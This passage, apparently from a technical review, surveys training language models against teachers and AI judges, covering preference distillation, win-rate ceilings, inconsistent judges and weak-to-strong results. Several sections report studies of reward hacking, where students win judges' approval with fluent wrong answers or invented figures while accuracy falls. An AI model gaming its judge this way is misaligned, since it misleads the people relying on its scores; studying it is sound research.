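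This may be another advantage of letting either the teacher's or the student's answer win. When some pairs favour the student over the teacher and others compare two of the student's answers, authorship alone no longer determines the label. In the first round of the Llama run, though, the teacher still won more than 90% of its pairs with the student.

The choice of losing answer matters too. Cai and colleagues trained students of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. The winners were GPT-4o programs that had passed their tests and the losers were programs that had failed, so the labels were reliable. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 59.7% when trained using failed programs from its own original model as losers, and 63.3% using failed programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. At every student size they tested, weaker models' failed programs led to higher scores than the student's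 own.

Their explanation is that a strong student's failures are often near misses, and making a near miss less likely also discourages much of what is correct. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero is a near miss, whereas one that returns the smallest number differs from the right answer in exactly the part that matters. This is plausible, but even failed programs with their words shuffled worked better than gibberish, so some of the benefit doesn't come from learning about particular mistakes.

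### When the teacher is the same model with extra information

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given information the student lacks, such as a worked solution. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) pairs their answers to each problem, with the teacher's answer as the preferred one and the current student's as the rejected one. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but uses the teacher as the reference policy.

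The ideal result, π* above, is a version of the teacher that favours its higher-reward answers, which Yu and colleagues present as an improvement on copying the teacher. In practice, nobody supplies that reward. The labels record only whether the teacher or the student wrote each answer, so they imply the same log-ratio reward that GAD's discriminator learns. Training on that reward does not push the student beyond matching the teacher.

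The method still did well on problems with checkable answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 61.5% to 65.2% on three mathematics competitions. Training it to match the teacher's token probabilities gave 64.2%, and GRPO gave 63.8%. The model's accuracy at using software tools rose from 61.3% to 72.0% with the method.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeachBack* that a teacher that can see the solution may give accurate answers that are bad to learn from. In one of their tests, a model that saw the whole solution was right 99% of the time and used about 1,300 tokens. Without the solution, the same model was right 80% of the time and used about 7,500 tokens, many of them to explore and check. A student that learns from the short answers may stop exploring and checking, which it needs to do when no solution is available.

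TeachBack therefore shows the teacher only the last part of a solution, presented as optional working notes, and trains one model on two opposite preferences. It prefers the teacher's answer when the prompt contains only the problem, and the student's answer when the prompt also contains the notes. The second preference encourages the teacher to keep exploring and checking. TeachBack assigns both labels without checking which answer is correct.

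The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved from 53.2% to 57.5% on three mathematics tests, while it scored 52.5% with SPIN and 52.9% with preference-based self-distillation. The result for preference-based self-distillation is hard to reconcile with the 7-point gain that Yu and colleagues reported for a model of the same size. The two groups used different training problems and only partly overlapping tests, so the method may be sensitive to its set-up.

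Ji and colleagues also varied the weight of the reversed preference. With no weight on it, both copies' answers became shorter and the final mathematics score was 45.4%. The score was 54.0% with either three quarters or all of the weight on it. In the run with all of the weight on it, the model never trained on a pair in which the teacher's answer won.

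## Does the teacher set a ceiling on what the student can learn?

A student that learns by winning comparisons can become better than its teacher. It earns its reward for essays that the judge prefers, whether or not they resemble the teacher's. (GAD is different, since its updates stop when the student matches the teacher.)

Even so, progress can stop for four reasons. The teacher's answers may be too weak to show the student anything better. The judge may prefer the worse essay. The student may almost never write the kind of essay it needs to learn to write. Or the student may beat the teacher so often that its rollouts all get nearly the same reward. Of these, only the teacher's quality would limit the student to the teacher's level, and it doesn't set that limit under the Bradley-Terry model.

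### Why every teacher leads to the same target

Zhang and Ranganath proved that the best policy under the Bradley-Terry model is the same whichever opponent it faces, because the essay with the highest score has the best chance of beating any reference. Their result also holds for any reward that strictly increases with the win probability.

Training therefore steers the student toward the essay the judge scores highest. If that is a moving essay with invented savings figures, the policy that earns the most reward writes that essay, and using a better teacher does not correct the judge.

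The result describes only the best policy, and most students will fall short of it. Among those students, comparison with a weak teacher favours consistency, while comparison with a strong one favours occasional excellent answers. Suppose one student's library essays all score 1, while another's score 3 half the time and −1 the other half. Against a teacher at −2, the steady student wins 95% of comparisons and the erratic one 86%. Against a teacher at 4, the steady student wins 5% and the erratic one 14%.

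Training also has to find the best policy, which is harder than defining it, and a student can stall far below any ceiling if the optimisation goes badly. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured its win rate against its starting version. When they used the judge from the final test as the reward, the standard method reached 42% to 55%, depending on the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With an imperfect reward model, it reached 55% to 70%. Across all their runs, how well the training had minimised its own loss predicted the test win rate better than the choice of reward or penalty did.

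### Essays the student almost never writes

With a penalty of strength β for straying from the starting policy π₀, the ideal policy has the same form as in DPO, but the reward is W(y), essay y's average win rate against the teacher:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(W(y)/β) / Z.

Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one essay relative to another by at most exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Even after an increase that large, an essay that started with a tiny probability may still be very unlikely.

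Suppose the student usually writes a library essay that scores 0 but occasionally writes one with proper costings that scores 3. The table shows how often the ideal student would write the better essay after training with β at 0.1.

| Starting probability of the better essay | Teacher at 1.5 | Teacher at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 0.16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.06% | 0.00016% |
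| Never | 0 | 0 |

The teacher matters here even under Bradley-Terry, because Zhang and Ranganath's result about opponents assumes no penalty. Against the teacher at 6, both essays nearly always lose, so the better one has little advantage to offset the penalty for straying. A teacher at −3 gives the same figures because both essays nearly always win. A weak teacher can therefore limit a student that has already passed it. The limit lies some way above the teacher's level, and the developer can raise it by switching to a harder reference.

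(GRPO's rescaling reduces the teacher's influence when the reward is a probability.)

A weaker penalty helps too. With β at 0.05 and the teacher at 1.5, the student would write the one-in-a-million essay 25% of the time. But a weaker penalty also makes it easier for the student to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, but in practice a student trained with GRPO can learn from an essay only after writing it. If the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the better essay, a group of eight rollouts will contain one less than 1% of the time. The teacher's essay doesn't help with this, because the judge reads it but the student never trains on it. Preference pairs are more direct, because the DPO loss can raise the probability of an essay that the student would almost never write.

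The student can apply what it learns on some prompts to others. If it learns from prompts about swimming pools and bus routes that essays with cost estimates tend to win, it will probably include more cost estimates in essays about libraries. A developer can check how serious the problem is before training by sampling a few hundred of the student's answers to some prompts and counting how many beat the teacher's. If none do, a better judge won't help much.

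Zhang and Ranganath have an exact result for a simpler method, in which a model writes two answers to each prompt and then undergoes fine-tuning on the preferred one. Its ideal win rate against its old self is

0.5 + 2 × Var(W),

where W is now an answer's average win rate against the model's own answers, and the formula averages the variance over prompts. If all the model's essays are equally good, the variance is zero and the method achieves nothing. If half its essays always beat the other half, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, the variance is 0.0625, and the new model beats the old one 62.5% of the time. So the variety in what the model already writes determines how much it can gain.

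### When the judge's preferences run in a circle

Bradley-Terry gives every essay a score, so there is always a single best essay. When there are no such scores, the teacher can determine what the student learns. Suppose the student can write four kinds of essay, A, B, C and D. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and D beats each of the others 60% of the time.

| Essay | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
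|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If the teacher always writes B, the student does best by writing A, which beats B 80% of the time. D beats B only 60% of the time, so training moves the student away from D, the only essay that beats all the others. The trained student scores well against its teacher, but it would lose to C 80% of the time and to D 60%.

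Updating the reference can make matters worse. If A becomes the new reference, the student learns C. If C then becomes the reference, the student learns B, and when B becomes the reference, it learns A again. By the end of each stage the student wins 80% of its comparisons, but after three stages it is back where it began.

A mixture of references works much better in this example. If the teacher writes A, B and C equally often, each of those essays wins half the time on average against the teacher's answers, while D wins 60%, so the student learns D. Storing several different answers per prompt therefore helps here, as well as protecting against a badly matched teacher.

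*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two real judges behave like this on AlpacaEval prompts. For each set of three models, it counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences among the three answers were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were of similar ability. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, regardless of which models were compared.

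Position bias explains part of this. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also had inconsistent preferences on prompts where the order made no difference, so it seems to apply different criteria to different pairs.

They also found that having the judge reason before its verdict reduced position bias but made inconsistent preferences more common, and that allowing ties made both problems worse. Inconsistency was highest when the answers were similar. These findings are a concern for training because the judge that Lei and colleagues used in training reasoned first and allowed ties, and a well-matched teacher is meant to produce answers similar to the student's.

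Averaging over many prompts removes most of the inconsistency. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case in which one model beat a second overall, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The ranking also depended on the fixed opponent, and only 61% of models kept their position when one typical opponent was replaced with another. These results are reassuring about a student's overall win rate but less so about training, because GRPO compares rollouts one prompt at a time.

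*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but they measured something different. They compared seven models' answers to each prompt and counted every answer that belonged to a group with inconsistent preferences. They treated contradictory verdicts in the two orders as ties, so a group could count as inconsistent when A beat B but both tied with C. Comparing seven answers also creates many more chances for an inconsistency than comparing three.

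To fix this, they removed the verdicts that created inconsistencies, about a fifth of the total, from a smaller judge's training data. This cut the share from 64% to 51%. The judge's agreement with people hardly changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%, so making preferences more consistent does not necessarily make them much better.

### Students that stayed below their teachers

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the picture was very different:

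| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The students had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. With the most training data, 98% of their answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57% before training. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

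Gudibande and colleagues describe imitation models as roughly limited by the abilities of the model they imitate. But their students scored 10 and 15, far below the teacher's 31. The students' own knowledge probably held them back, which would explain why starting with a larger model helped more than adding imitation data. The experiment also tested only copying, and the paper leaves open whether reinforcement learning with the stronger model would do better.

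In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested a setup closer to training against a teacher. They fine-tuned each student on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired one GPT-3.5 answer with one student answer, had GPT-4 choose the better one, and trained the student on these preferences with DPO. For most students, this raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

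The gain largely disappeared in a fairer comparison, where students fine-tuned only on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the teacher's answers and judged the pairs, training on its verdicts added little or nothing to fine-tuning on its answers. The earlier gain came mainly from GPT-4's verdicts making up for a weak teacher.

This is a strong result because the test favoured the method that lost. GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same prompt it had used in training, so the students trained on its verdicts had been optimised for this test. But those students trained on one fixed set of pairs. Direct Nash Optimization generates new answers in every round, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with it matched GPT-4o, though that Llama was also a newer and better starting model. The 2024 result shows that copying a good teacher can be hard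 to beat, but it leaves open how far repeated rounds can go.

A further experiment points to the student as the limit. Sharma and colleagues trained two models of similar size on each other's preference data:

| Student | Trained on pairs with Llama's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved the win rate by less than 3 points, while changing the student moved it by more than 23.

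Sharma and colleagues offer a toy explanation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers are around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. A student that learns from preferences between its own answers improves but still does worse than one that copies the teacher, because its own answers include no excellent ones to reinforce. This explanation fits the table of rare essays above, but it fits their own experiment less well because each pair there included an answer from the teacher.

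### Students that passed their teachers

Experiments with teachers weaker than their students provide the clearest evidence that a teacher need not limit what a student can learn. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students with the help of 4-billion-parameter teachers. The student's reward came from a program that checked its answers, and the teacher only adjusted the updates.

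At each token, let g be the change that the correctness reward alone would make to the student's preferences over the next token. Let d be the direction in which reinforcement learning had earlier changed the teacher's preferences, scaled to length 1. The method replaces g with

g + λ(d · g)d,

where λ is normally 0.5. The part of the update that lies along the teacher's direction becomes 1.5 times as large, and the rest stays the same. If the correctness reward pushes the student away from the teacher, the method strengthens that push too, after a gradual start. And if g is zero, the whole expression is zero, so the teacher can speed up learning but can't make the student stop at the teacher's level.

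| | Mathematics | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| Correctness reward alone | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| New method | 51.9 | 55.2 |

The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how quickly the students improved as well as their final level. The learning curves show more clearly that on-policy distillation improved quickly and then levelled off near the teacher's level, while the new method continued past it. In one case, a teacher that solved 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%.

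The method can't help with a saturated group, where g is zero. It also needs the teacher's token probabilities from before and after the teacher's reinforcement learning, so it can't use teachers that return only text.

Other methods still train the student to imitate a teacher but change what it imitates. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds an artificial teacher by applying a weak model's improvement to the student's own starting model. In a comparison on three tasks by Park and colleagues, students trained this way averaged 49.2, compared with 44.0 for the weak teacher and 60.8 for Park and colleagues' own method.

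*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning with the reward log(π_T/π_ref), where π_T is the teacher and π_ref is a reference policy. If that reward is weighted by k relative to the penalty for diverging from π_ref, the ideal student is proportional to π_ref(π_T/π_ref)^k. When k is 1, the ideal student matches the teacher. When k is 2, if the reference policy discusses money in 50% of its library essays and the teacher does so in 80%, the ideal student would do so in 94%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the teacher's shift away from the reference policy was in the right direction. The paper tested the idea on mathematics and code, where a program can check whether answers are correct.

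A stronger teacher may not help a student that learns by imitation. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the student's best score rose with the teacher's size only until the teacher was about as large as the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the benefit depends on whether the teacher's token probabilities separate the student's correct rollouts from its incorrect ones.

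In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the teacher answer each question many times and treated an answer as correct if it received more than 70% of the votes. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's solutions that matched those answers, trained a reward model on labelled solutions from both models, and then used reinforcement learning.

A 3-billion-parameter student scored 83.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 81.0% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher. They effectively tied on a broader knowledge test, with 40.02% for the student and 39.88% for the teacher, and the student was 4 points behind on a harder variant of the mathematics problems. A vote over many answers is usually more accurate than a single answer, so the student may have learned from answers that were more accurate than the teacher's ordinary output.

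With a 70-billion-parameter teacher that scored 93.2% on GSM8K, the same student reached 82.6%, slightly less than with the weaker teacher. The student's own ability seems to have limited its score on those problems. The stronger teacher did help on the knowledge test, raising the student's score to 44.5%.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained students on preference pairs in which both answers came from weak models. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so a student can learn from a pair what makes one answer better, even if it could already outperform both.

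The test used an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. In each pair, the winning answer came from a small Qwen or Llama model and the losing one from a still smaller model of the same family, with nobody judging the answers.

| Winner's model | Winner's own average | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
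| Qwen, 3 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The same student scored 63.0 when trained on a standard dataset with answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o. The teacher was weaker than the student in two of the three rows, but in the best row the teacher, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, started level with the student.

Copying weak answers can make a model worse. In a related test, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 63.9 to 56.1 after fine-tuning on the winning answers from a set of weak pairs. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

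Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Training moves the student towards the better of two teachers and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points towards the truth on average, even if both are poor. With enough dimensions, the teachers' errors matter little because they rarely align with the student's own. Language models trained on similar text probably share more of their errors than the teachers in this proof, so the guarantee may not apply well to them.

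The method also has no natural stopping point, because both answers in each pair come from other models and the gap between them stays open however much the student changes. If the pairs compared the teacher's answers with the current student's, the gap would close as the student approached the teacher. Geng and colleagues demonstrated the lack of a stopping point with a model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer. After training on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1. The student had passed its teacher, but by turning nearly every word into a heading, which nobody would want.

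Widening the gap between the two models improved the results only until it reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the student worse than it was before training. The student became less likely to produce either answer in those pairs, which the DPO loss allows. Since both answers were much better than what the student could write, it was probably unlearning good behaviour.

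### Checkable answers and judges' verdicts

Most of the students that clearly passed their teachers did so on questions with checkable answers.

| Study | Did the student pass the teacher? | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | Roughly level | Crowd workers and GPT-4 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | No, well below | Checkable factual questions |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not compared directly | GPT-4's or Claude's verdicts |
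| Park and colleagues | Yes | Checkable answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes with the weaker teacher, no with the stronger | Checkable answers |
| Geng and colleagues | Yes | Mostly checkable answers |

The main exception is AlpacaEval 2, the only benchmark Geng and colleagues used that relies on a judge comparing answers. The student's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while the model that wrote its winning answers scored 17.8. A judge can therefore score a student far above its teacher, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of the lead comes from quality and how much from style.

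The training signals differed too. Park and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded answers that agreed with a usually correct vote. With rewards like these, a student surpasses its teacher by getting more answers right. A student trained on a judge's comparisons does so by moving towards whatever the judge prefers, so how much it really improves depends on the judge. None of the studies in the table trained a student to beat a stronger teacher's essays and then showed with independent evidence that the student's were better. The Llama student that matched GPT-4o comes closest, but GPT-4o both rated its training answers and judged the final comparison.

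## How much does the result depend on what the judge knows?

A judge can sometimes pick the better of two answers without knowing the correct one. But on questions of fact, mathematics or specialist knowledge, a judge that can't find the answer itself often does little better than chance. A student trained on its judgments may then become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

### When comparing is easier than answering

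Comparing two answers can be easier than judging one alone. If only one of two essays about closing a town's library estimates how much the closure would save, a judge can see which essay addresses savings without knowing anything about the town's budget. In mathematics, if two solutions agree until the fourth step, the judge only has to work out which fourth step is right.

Now suppose both essays give a figure for the saving, $400,000 a year in one and $40,000 in the other. Nothing in either text shows which figure is right. A judge that doesn't know what libraries cost has to go by something else, such as which essay sounds more confident, reads better, or agrees with the reference answer.

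Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. The verdict on a subjective task depends on which criteria the judge chooses and how it weighs them, while on an objective task the criterion is clear, usually correctness, and the verdict depends on how rigorously the judge applies it. Developers mostly compare answers with a teacher's on subjective tasks, but an essay can contain dozens of factual claims, so the judge has to both choose and weigh criteria and check facts rigorously.

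### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge can grade answers to a question it would get wrong itself. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had analysts with degrees in finance mark each one correct or incorrect. They gave each judge pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer and asked which was more correct.

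The table shows each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If the correct answer is listed first in half of the pairs, a judge with a kappa of 0.30 picks the correct answer about 65% of the time, and a judge with a kappa of 0.78 does so about 89% of the time.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
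|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder in general, which could explain some of the drop. But giving the judge a correct reference answer removes most of the drop, so the judges mainly lacked the answer. These judges are also fairly old, and a current model would fail fewer of these questions, though a developer training a stronger student will usually want to use harder ones.

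A judge that can answer most of the questions in a benchmark will agree well with people on average, even if its verdicts on the remaining questions are nearly worthless. Those remaining questions are often the ones a strong student can still learn from.

The judge's knowledge is likely to matter in specialist work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Three models scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model did the grading, its results differed substantially from the human examiners'.

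### When the teacher is wrong

The column for the judge's own answer is the most relevant one for training against a teacher. When a judge uses its own answer as the reference, that reference is correct on the questions the judge can answer and wrong on the others. It raised agreement for all five judges on the questions they could answer. On the questions they couldn't, it lowered agreement for four judges and left the fifth unchanged, although each drop is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

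Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references that were deliberately wrong or unrelated to the question. Wrong references led judges to reject correct answers, but unrelated ones did not. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

Wrong references are not rare. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, and 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4's reference contains a sign error that gives an area of 0, and it wrongly states that the points lie on a line.

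Suppose the teacher is right on 90% of questions and the judge rewards the student simply for agreeing with the teacher.

| Student | Right answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right on eight ninths of what the teacher gets right, with no errors in common | 80% | 80% |
| Copy of the teacher | 90% | 100% |
| Copy that corrects half of the teacher's errors | 95% | 95% |
| Always right | 100% | 90% |

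While the student is well below the teacher's level, agreement with the teacher is a reasonable guide, because every correct answer the student learns raises its reward, though learning one of the teacher's mistakes raises it just as much. Above the teacher's level, agreement is misleading, because a perfect student gets a lower reward than an exact copy of the teacher.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a version of this for questions with two possible answers. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, scoring the models against the judge's answers exactly reverses their true order. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the order still changed a lot when the researchers ranked ten leading models on a knowledge test using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time.

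A judge that compares two answers can do better than this, because it can prefer the student's. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the teacher has made a mistake. A student that makes the same mistake ties and gets 0.5. A student that gives the right answer wins with probability k, so correcting the teacher earns more on average only if k is above 0.5. The figures for GPT-4o judging without a reference suggest that k is about 0.89 on questions it can answer and 0.65 on questions it can't. For Phi-4, the figure on questions it can't answer is 0.46, so a student would earn about as much by sharing the teacher's mistake as by correcting it.

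Those numbers are probably optimistic for training, because the wrong answers in the test came from models of very mixed ability, and a strong teacher's mistakes should be harder to spot. A judging prompt like the one described earlier, which presents the teacher's answer as a high-quality reference, would presumably lower k further.

The easiest remedy is to check the teacher's answers before training. Each stored answer is reused for every rollout on its prompt, so a developer has to check it only once. Krumdick and colleagues found that model-written references that people had checked for correctness worked nearly as well as human-written ones. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge given good references agreed more closely with the analysts than GPT-4o did when given unchecked model-written references.

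### A judge that knows the answer but doesn't use it

In one experiment in Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the student had to add up the pictures drawn by three children. It correctly found the three counts, 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored this answer 0.82 and accepted it. A model of that size can surely add three numbers, but the solution it was reading was fluent and correct in every step except the last.

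In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how often a judge accepts wrong answers to the kind of problem it can solve. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems on its own, but it accepted 72% of wrong answers to such problems, even when told to recompute the result. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, although it could still see the answer it was judging.

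This should work because a judge that settles on an answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, here 7%. That limit gives little protection when the judge is often wrong. On programming problems, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

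A judge can't grade an essay by looking for an exact match. It could still write down what it thinks the closure would save before reading either essay, but nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

### Training with a judge that is no better than the student

These weaknesses matter more in training than in grading, because training makes the judge a target. Wang trained small Qwen students on school mathematics with a variety of judges, which saw the solution but no reference and answered only yes or no. The 1.5-billion-parameter student started with 61% of test problems right. These are its results after 150 steps:

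| Source of reward | Student's accuracy | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 43% | 78%, 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% | 65%, 93% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 59% | 69%, 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% | 66%, 78% |
| True answers | 65% | – |

Every judge rated the student's work more highly as training went on, but none of them made the student better. More accurate judges did less damage, though a judge's size alone didn't reliably predict its accuracy. With a student of half a billion parameters, three judges of 7 or 8 billion at first accepted between 16% and 28% of wrong answers. Later in training, the Qwen judge accepted 47% of them, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%.

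The smallest student's results are weaker evidence about accuracy, since even rewards based on the true answers gave it no clear gain. The same caution applies to Zhou, where the student trained on its own verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%, but rewards based on the true answers would have raised accuracy by only about 3 points in such a short run. The gap between 94% and 20% is still a failure of the reward. The gap was much smaller when the student could reason at length, because it then got most problems right and had fewer wrong answers that could pass.

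A judge weaker than the student can still improve it, at least at first. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve 67% of the problems. The student started slightly below that and peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% when the reward came from true answers. The student overtook its judge, which is good evidence that judging can be easier than answering, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. On a task without an answer key, the developer would have no way to tell when to stop training.

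Giving the judge a short critique of each solution helped. A copy of the student wrote the critiques and earned reward when the judge agreed with them. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and stayed there for much longer. A teacher's answer, when correct, may similarly help a weak judge by showing where the two solutions differ, but unlike a critique, a stored answer isn't written in response to the student's solution.

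Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*. They rewarded students with the judge's probability of answering "yes" to a whole solution, and with a strong judge this worked about as well as using true answers. Beforehand, they measured how well each judge's signal tracked correctness on school mathematics, on a scale where the answer key scores 100. Qwen3-8B scored 88 and Llama 3.1 8B 82.

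It's not obvious why their students improved and Wang's didn't. Their judges were stronger relative to some of the students, several of which had under a billion parameters. Wang's recipe also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes it easier for training to exploit the judge's weak spots. Either difference could be the main cause. Shen and colleagues' best set-up combined the judge with true answers to some of the problems, which helped keep the judge's reward stable.

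### What the student takes from the judge

A judge might pass on to a student both its knowledge of particular answers and its opinions about whole kinds of question, and none of these experiments separates the two. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) separates them in 814 training runs. The students, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time.

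Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included the answer key, five judges of roughly the student's size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could see the correct answer.

The smaller judges needed a higher threshold for accepting answers. A judge usually accepts any answer it rates as more likely right than wrong, but at that threshold the main judge accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only half, or only 35%, of the untrained student's answers.

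The table gives the results for Llama on one of the three question sets. The score is 100 for a correct answer and 50 for "I don't know", with correctness based on the true answers instead of the grader's verdicts. The last column shows how many capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire, the student knew before training and refused to give afterwards.

| Grader | Score on new questions | Known capitals refused |
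|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Judge that sees the correct answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting half | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |

#### Knowledge stays behind

The knowledgeable graders improved the student, but little, if any, of the improvement came from teaching it answers. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with the untrained one following a simple rule. It sampled 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" to the questions where those answers agreed least. With the same number of refusals, students graded against the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained student, those graded by Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those graded by the judge with the correct answers scored 1.0 above it. The last two differences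 are too small to distinguish from zero.

Out of every hundred answers, 1.5 to 2.0 changed from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes happen with any grader. After subtracting them, the grader's knowledge added between 0.4 and 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

A reward can only choose among answers the student already gives. If the student says "Lyon" and the grader rejects it, the student learns something about that question but nothing about the next one. For the same reason, a judge's mistakes mostly don't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points.

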